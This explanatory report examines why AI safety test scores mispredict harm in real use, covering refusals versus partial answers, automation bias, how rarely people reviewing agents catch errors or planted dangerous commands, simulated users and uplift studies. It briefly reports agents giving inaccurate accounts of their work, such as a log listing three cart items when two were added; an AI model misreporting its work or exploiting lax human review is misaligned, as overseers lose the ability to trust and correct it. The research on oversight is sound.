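Someone refused by a single chatbot can turn to another chatbot or a search engine within seconds, so the refusal resembles the age checks. People are most likely to look elsewhere when they still need an answer an hour later, as someone in pain does, and least likely when they were only curious. If a request needs a very capable model and every such model refuses it, the remaining sources are much less useful, so the restriction works more like the change in the gas supply.

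### Partial answers in place of refusals

OpenAI's main response to the weaknesses of flat refusals is a training method called *safe completions*, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then answer fully or refuse. GPT-5 learned to give as much help as it safely can. It may answer in full, give general information without operational details, or decline with a short reason and a safer alternative. It should still refuse if the user clearly intends harm.

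During training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A dangerous reply with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. To use invented scores, a flat refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe partial answer might get 1 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, so training favors it over the flat refusal. The helpfulness score also counts good alternatives and clear reasons, so the model can get a reward even when it has to decline.

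Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. Safe completions improved safety on *dual-use* prompts, where the same information could serve a good or bad purpose. On prompts that seemed malicious, overall safety was similar, but the safe-completion model's safe replies scored more than a point higher on the four-point helpfulness scale. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were probably less severe.

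They also had people judge replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without showing them OpenAI's policy. Reviewers rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. GPT-5 beat the older o3 by similar margins, but those two models differ in many other ways.

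*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers a model towards explaining its refusals and suggesting safe alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses.

The human and automated graders in OpenAI's tests all read replies to other people's questions. The tests therefore show that the replies became more useful without becoming less safe overall, but they don't show whether fewer people went to a worse source. A partial answer could satisfy someone who would otherwise have searched a forum, or it could leave out the one detail they needed, and they would search the forum anyway.

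Suppose that model B in the earlier example gives partial answers instead of refusing. If these answers harm 0.5% of the people who get them and cut the share who then go to the source with the 8% harm rate from 50% to 20%, B's replies harm 0.8% of everyone who asks, up from 0.6%. A model-level test would therefore rank the version that refuses first, even though partial answers lower total harm from 2.2% to about 1.4%. With these figures, partial answers lower total harm if they reduce the share who switch by more than about six percentage points.

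## People checking the work of AI agents

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an AI agent acts by itself. It can delete files, send email or buy a plane ticket in a series of steps its user may never look at. Developers therefore often have a person approve risky actions in advance or review the finished work. A company might accept an agent that fails 5% of its tasks because it expects a reviewer to catch most of the failures, but a test of the agent alone can't show whether the reviewer will.

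### Missed warnings in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists began testing this assumption when computers took over much of the monitoring in aircraft. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simple simulator, half of them with a computerised aid. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button when, for example, a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges were always right.

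Students without a computer aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, and those with it missed 41%, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

People without the aid outperformed those with it only on the events the aid got wrong. The paper's abstract omits this limit, which makes the result sound like a benefit reversal. The aid helped overall: students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, and those without it to 83.7, according to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. However, a student who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88. The students corrected about six of its errors and made about five of their own, so their checking added almost nothing to its accuracy.

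In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. Displaying "Verify" with each recommendation made no difference, nor did telling students that they must verify or adding a second crew member. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error in advance followed 2.6 of six wrong recommendations on average, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

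Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though they said afterwards that such a warning would not be enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

### Reviewing a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its user a *trace* made up of its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

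In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none got to the right answer. Another participant believed a log that listed three items added to the cart, when the agent had added only two, and ended up with the wrong food order.

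The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But a flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, and an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

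For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
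| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Error uptake was therefore 46% both times, and the small gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant.

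The checklist may have caused that confidence. It showed a green tick beside each requirement described as met in the agent's trace, even if the agent had not met it.

### Checks that miss the defect

People can miss an agent's errors even when they try to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the basic tests supplied with the task. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

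In 65 of the 71 cases, participants had gone beyond the required tests, but in 23 cases they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

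Telling reviewers to check more may achieve little if they don't know where to look. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and in ordinary work people seldom get a list of the errors they missed.

Supervision can work better when the problem is visible on the screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs when supervising an agent. But they paid less attention to parts of the page the agent wasn't using.

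### Showing raters the evidence without the verdict

A second AI can also help a reviewer by checking the first one's work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested nine versions of such help at Google DeepMind. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this the raters saw.

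On its own, the fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right about 60% of the time, less often than the raters. The table shows how raters did on these sentences.

| What raters saw | Fact-checker's verdict was right | Fact-checker's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
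| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Showing raters everything helped them most when the fact-checker was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. Showing them only search results and quotations helped less when the fact-checker was right but did no detectable harm when it was wrong, and it was the only version that significantly raised overall accuracy.

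Every version used the same fact-checker, with the same error rate, but raters could adopt its errors more easily in some versions than in others. A rater who sees a verdict can copy it without reading anything else, but has to reach one alone when shown only quotations. Suppose the fact-checker finds a page saying that a bridge opened in 1931 and reopened after repairs in 1952, and wrongly approves a sentence that dates the opening to 1952. The verdict would mislead the rater, but the quotation would help the rater reject the sentence. Quotations help less if the fact-checker has found the wrong page.

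Showing raters the verdict is sometimes better, because hiding it removes some of the benefit they get when the AI is right. For example, if showing them everything lowered their accuracy on the fact-checker's errors to 50%, it would still be the better format for an AI that was wrong less than about a third of the time. The fact-checker was wrong on about 40% of these difficult sentences but only 12% of the whole set.

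With practice, the raters became much better at judging sentences unaided, and by a later round, showing them only the quoted evidence no longer helped significantly. Seeing the verdict, reasoning and confidence score made them less accurate than having no help. This isn't a benefit reversal as defined here, because the fact-checker alone did poorly on these sentences.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested another format on a wider range of questions. Raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this raised raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, and only the first gain was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues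 interpret the difference as overreliance. But raters did no worse on the AI's errors than they had without help, so unlike Jain's experiment, this one doesn't show that seeing the AI's answers hurt accuracy.

### What an approval rate can show

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

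A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests may be fine. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who rejects those 10 and 20 harmless ones has an approval rate of 97%. So does a user who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones. In general,

approval rate = (1 − q) × g + q × b

where *q* is the share of requests that are bad, *g* is the approval rate for good requests and *b* is the approval rate for bad ones. Error uptake is *b*. If 1% of requests are bad, raising *b* from 0% to 100% changes the overall approval rate by only one percentage point. To measure *b*, researchers need to know which requests are bad, so they usually plant some, as in the medical trials.

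Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, did this with people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the others. At those rates, they would have approved 93.6% of all requests if only 1% had gone beyond the tasks. That is almost the same as the earlier figure for Claude Code, even though these participants stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

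But not all of those actions were harmful. Of the 34 participants, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, while 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Testers did much worse in Anthropic's own experiment, which hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the difference, but people who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

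The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, an uptake of 86% is far from what a company would expect of a safeguard. It also leaves little room for a ranking reversal, because uptake can't rise much further.

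The kind of request seems to matter too. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is only weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

Surveys also suggest that people review some things more carefully than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of software practitioners said that they read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write often approve at least one type of action without close review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that reviewers approved 36.8% of agents' proposed code changes in their later reviews, up from 30.1% in their earlier ones. This rise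 is as hard to interpret as a high approval rate, because the rates alone don't show how many of the approved changes were bad.

Yan's experiment does not support the idea that fewer requests would make people less tired and so more careful. A separate group of 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then faced about 11 requests each, while the group that decided on everything faced 18. They let through 60% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the other group. The experiment doesn't show why. Participants may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, which would be a form of risk compensation.

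## How to read a model's safety score

A score from a model-level test is good evidence about a model's replies. It can show which of two models gives fewer harmful replies to the same inputs, and whether an update has made a model worse. If the share of harmful replies to the same 1,000 prompts rises from 1% to 3% after an update, the developer has a reason to hold the update back, even without a user study.

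Predicting harm in use takes four more figures, which have to come from somewhere else.

| What the score leaves out | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| What users type | Real conversations, graded by the same rules as the test |
| Error uptake | An experiment in which the researchers know which answers are wrong |
| Amount of use | The developer's usage logs |
| The alternative source | A comparison group with its ordinary tools |

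Error uptake matters most when the models score close together, because it can't rise enough to cancel out a very large lead. If the error rates are 2% and 3% and the errors are equally severe, the ranking reverses when uptake is 80% for the model with fewer errors and 50% for the other. A small lead on a safety test is therefore weak evidence about which model is safer to use.

### How far scores predict results with users

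*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b on 396 multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. It also had 650 people answer some questions alone and others with one of the two models.

When the models worked alone and could answer freely, GPT-4o led by 25 percentage points on average. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points if people used the chatbot from the start and to 5 points if they tried the question themselves first. The ranking didn't change, but a company might decide that a 5-point lead doesn't justify paying for the larger model.

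The scores were worse at predicting which questions people would get right. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If users had reproduced the model's results, it would have been around 0.9.

Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, with the user entering the question almost word for word and then submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues also looked at conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of them. Often the user had asked a related but different question, or left out a number the model needed. Most of these failures therefore came from what users typed, as in some of the Oxford conversations. Measuring error uptake alone would have missed them.

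The test's format also affected the results. When the models had to answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards require, their scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. Letting the models answer freely cut the difference to 10 points, so a developer can make a test more realistic without recruiting users.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced a framework called HALIE and tested four language models alone and with users. On questions about US foreign policy, Davinci did best alone and Jumbo did worst, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. On nutrition questions, the model that did worst alone tied for best with users.

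The foreign policy result fits the definition of a ranking reversal, but each subject had only six questions, so one question changed a model's solo score by 17 percentage points. With four models and five subjects, a few swaps in rank could easily arise by chance. Across all subjects, people were clearly most accurate with TextDavinci, at 69% compared with 48–54% for the other three models.

### When people and AI do better together

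*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system that updates this analysis automatically and covers 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so that studies with different measures can be compared.

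| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helps people, but people with AI do worse than the better of the two does alone. The second row is a demanding comparison. A negative number there often means that people improved but still scored below the AI alone, so it doesn't by itself show a benefit reversal.

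Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that how well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two of the three tasks the researchers cite from a single study show the contrast. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people using the AI. It was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with its help. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

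If a model scores well above unaided users, a sensible first guess is therefore that people using it will score somewhere between the two. Both analyses also found that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. This is evidence against the idea that better models usually make their users perform worse, though it comes from comparing different experiments rather than two models on the same task.

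Results differed greatly between studies, so readers can infer little about any one product from these averages. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone, which makes the second row less certain than the first.

### Two checkers who each miss things

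No model identified more than 70% of the hazards in a laboratory safety benchmark, so its creators judged the models unsafe to deploy. Radpour disagrees and defends using imperfect AI as a second checker.

Suppose a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%, that they miss hazards independently, and that the person acts on every correct warning. A hazard gets through only if both miss it, which happens for 20% × 30% = 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the person alone.

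But the person may look less carefully with an AI to help. If they now catch only 20% of hazards, the pair misses 80% × 30% = 24%, which is worse than the 20% the person misses alone. The pair does as well as the person alone if the person still catches a third of the hazards, since two thirds of 30% is 20%.

| Hazards the person still catches | Pair misses, with an AI that catches 70% | Pair misses, with an AI that catches 85% |
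|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 3% |
| 60% | 12% | 6% |
| One third | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 24% | 12% |
| None | 30% | 15% |

The last column shows how a ranking reversal could happen. If people stay fully alert with the weaker AI but catch fewer than 60% of hazards with the better one, the pair with the better AI misses more than the pair with the weaker one. A benefit reversal is impossible with the better AI because it catches more hazards than the person did alone. Even if the person stops looking, the pair misses only 15%.

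This calculation assumes that the hazards an AI misses are no harder for people to catch than the rest. The person's care matters only for those hazards, since the AI catches the others. If a fully alert person catches 80% of all hazards but only half of the ones the AI misses, the pair misses 15%. If the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the pair misses 20%, the same as the person alone.

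Errors can also overlap because the person defers to the AI, which Radpour considers the most dangerous case. A chemist might notice that static electricity could build up near a solvent, then drop the concern because the AI's list doesn't mention it. Asking the chemist to write down hazards before seeing the list could reduce deference, but it wouldn't catch a hazard that both the chemist and the AI would miss.

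Radpour expects an advisory AI's errors to stay largely independent of people's lapses, but supports this with projected figures rather than an experiment. The Madrid simulation gives a reason to doubt this, because doctors often made the same errors as the AI without seeing its suggestions. People also ignore correct warnings. If the person in the example stayed alert but acted on only half of them, the pair would miss 13% of hazards instead of 6%.

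### A minimal user study

To compare two models properly, researchers need five sets of results: people alone with their ordinary tools, people with model A, people with model B, and each model alone on the same cases. They should assign people to the three groups at random, as Dell'Acqua did when he gave recruiters either a better or a worse AI.

Final accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that makes many errors people catch from one that makes few errors people accept. A study should therefore use cases with known answers and separately report how often people accept the model's errors and how often they reject its correct advice.

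Uptake is hard to compare between two models because the better model's remaining errors probably occur in more difficult cases, so people may catch fewer of them even if they check just as carefully. One solution is to plant the same few wrong answers in both groups and leave the models' other answers unchanged. Evaluators can use the planted errors to test whether people check less with the better model, and the natural errors to measure how much damage each model's own mistakes do.

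Suppose people act on 30% of the planted errors with model A and 45% with model B. If each person judges one wrong answer, a study needs about 163 people per group, or 489 across three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 45 people per group, about the size of Dell'Acqua's groups, and only one such decision per person, a study would usually miss a difference this large.

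*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the number of people needed to about 276 per group. In their paper on dangerous capabilities, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting an effect, because missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. At the 5% significance level, that takes about 268 people per group.

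Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people needed, but the reduction is less than proportional because someone who accepts one error is more likely to accept the next. If each person judges ten wrong answers and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, about 46 people per group are enough. But if a model errs in 5% of cases, each person would have to review about 200 cases to see ten naturally occurring errors, and planting errors at a higher rate may make people more suspicious than usual.

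Such a study can be cheap when members of the public can take part. Chang and colleagues paid participants $5 each plus 10 cents per correct answer, so 489 people would cost about $2,500 plus bonuses. A study of doctors would cost far more. The guidelines also advise researchers to keep the model version fixed, check whether the comparison group is secretly using AI, and treat the result as evidence about one combination of model, task, users and setting.

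### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have another model play the user. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to play patients in 1,273 cases from a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. Six models each talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose one of four answers. The models scored within 6 points of their results on the ordinary exam questions when patients described their condition neutrally, but their accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points when patients insisted on a wrong explanation.

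ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B with neutral simulated patients (64.0% to 61.3%) but lower with biased ones (25.0% to 35.5%). This doesn't count as a ranking reversal because no real people took part, but it shows that what users type could change which model does best. The models are old, and the simulated patients were an extreme case because they never changed their minds.

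Accuracy recovered by about 10 to 39 points for most models when a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the conversation and made the final decision. Zuo and colleagues recommend separating the conversation from the decision in this way. But part of the gain may come from o1-mini being better at medical questions, especially when it replaced a weaker model.

Simulations like this can expose a weakness, but they are less reliable for estimating how often real users will encounter it. In the Oxford trial, results from simulated patients did not predict how real participants would do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in customer service. An AI agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers, but up to 77.8% when language models did. The simulated customers were politer, gave more information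 at the start and complained less when something went wrong, all of which made the agent's job easier.

The result also depends on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated customer, and the agent's success rate moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then compared simulated customers with real ones in the US, on tasks of varying difficulty. The simulated success rates were off by about 12 points on average for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer relying on simulated users could therefore miss a problem that mainly affects one group.

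To estimate error uptake, a simulator has to reproduce how willing people are to rely on an answer. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared models with 50 people from an earlier experiment, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look the answer up. Among the models whose probability of relying on the answer they measured, the closest to the human results was off by 22.5 points on average.

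When Wang and Hu compared reliance across subjects such as law and mathematics, the same model's estimates of the differences were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6. A simulator that relied too much by the same amount in every subject could still be useful for these comparisons, because the bias would cancel out. Wang and Hu tested only open models, against one human study, so a stronger model might do better.

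Training a simulator on real conversations brings its results somewhat closer to those of real users. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on part of their data and tested it on new questions. For GPT-4o, training raised the correlation between the simulator's results and those of real users from 0.41 to 0.63. For Llama, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.65, but testing Llama alone already gave 0.61, so the simulator added little. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.7 between simulated and human judgements of AI assistants in maths tutoring and document writing. This suggests simulators may help predict which assistant people will like, but people can like an assistant that misleads them.

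Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many systems, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That is a reasonable compromise, as long as any claim about real users is based on the results from people.

### What uplift studies add

Some developers already run user studies to measure *uplift*, the improvement in people's performance on dangerous tasks when they have the model. In the better designs, the comparison group can search the web, so the result reflects what the model adds beyond web search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, whose results range from no significant uplift to novices becoming 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks.

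The same ratio of performance with the model to performance without it can be good or bad news, depending on the task. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, which is reassuring when the task is making a pathogen but disappointing when it is deciding whether to see a doctor. A safety report should also give the success rates with and without the model, because a fourfold uplift could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%.

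Uplift, like final accuracy, combines the benefit of good answers with the harm from bad ones, so an uplift study should also measure error uptake.

Researchers disagree about how formal these studies should be. After a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded that seeking statistical power doesn't make sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes people's work. Watching a novice react to a failed experiment may well reveal a risk that a success rate wouldn't show. But describing a few people can't show that one model is safer than another. That requires the larger samples Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

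### Warnings beside the model's replies

If people accept too many errors, a developer could try to make them more careful. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension that sends each chatbot reply to a second model, usually from a different company. If the second model finds a problem such as overconfidence, invented facts or flattery, the extension displays a flag under the reply. For two weeks, 45 people used the extension during their ordinary conversations, with the flags hidden in the first week and shown in the second.

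Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users said the extension had made them more aware of potential harms. But they questioned, checked or corrected a flagged reply in their next message only slightly more often when they could see the flag (10.8% of the time) than when they couldn't (8.7%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. They also reported checking important information elsewhere slightly less often in the second week, though this too could be due to chance.

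The extension may have encouraged some risk compensation. One participant said it made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". This resembles the implied truth effect in news headlines, and it could cause harm if the second model misses an error.

The study had no control group, so other changes between the two weeks could have hidden an effect or produced one. It also measured only what people typed next, so it would have missed anyone who checked a fact on another website. The second model flagged about 44% of replies, mostly for minor concerns, so ignoring many of the flags may have been reasonable. Because nobody established which flagged replies were wrong, the study can't show whether people became less likely to accept errors.

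General warnings seem to help even less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people check AI answers and found that reminders such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had weak and mixed effects. Links to sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Telling people where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study it helped them detect errors in three kinds of task.

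Developers have a reason to publish more than an average score. A pharmacist who knows that a model is right 97% of the time still doesn't know which answers to check. A pharmacist who also knows that it is right only 80% of the time about doses for children can check those answers and spend less time on the rest.

### Models replaced before the study ends

User studies can take months to plan, run and analyse, and by then the developer may have released a better model. The Oxford trial, for example, appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their paper on dangerous capabilities, and a reader may reasonably question whether studies are worth paying for if their results are already out of date when published.

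Some findings about users still hold after the models change. The 2024 and 2026 meta-analyses share almost no studies, and the first covered mostly older kinds of AI rather than chatbots. Yet both found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI. The general pattern held through a large change in technology, though the size of the effect in a particular product may change.

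An old study can also show when a new one is necessary. Suppose it found that 2% of the old model's answers led to a harmful decision. A new model that errs in 1.5% of its answers can't do worse, even if people act on every error. One that errs in 4% will do worse if people act on more than half of its errors, so the developer should test that model with people. This assumes that the new errors are no more severe and that people ask for the same kinds of help.

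Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more ambitious shortcut, using data from older models to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would run experiments only as spot checks and on models with worrying predictions. The ChatBench results give reason for caution. Even when Chang and colleagues combined the accuracy of people alone and the model alone on each question, the correlation with people's accuracy using the model was only 0.55 to 0.63. Predicting a model's average is easier than predicting single questions, so the idea may still work. But a formula fitted to older models would fail if people began checking answers less because the new model seemed so reliable, which is the change a safety researcher most needs to detect.

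For many consumer products, the simplest solution is for the developer to prepare the study's cases, planted errors and grading once, then recruit new participants for each major release. Each round would also need a new group working without the model, because search engines and other ordinary tools change. A few hundred people can complete short online tasks quickly, so recruitment doesn't have to delay a release by months.

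This won't work for outcomes that take a long time to appear, such as whether patients recover or attackers find a flaw in a program. In those cases, a hospital or software company can keep one model version long enough to study it. If it prefers to upgrade every few months, it can still measure error uptake after each upgrade by having specialists recheck a random sample of decisions.
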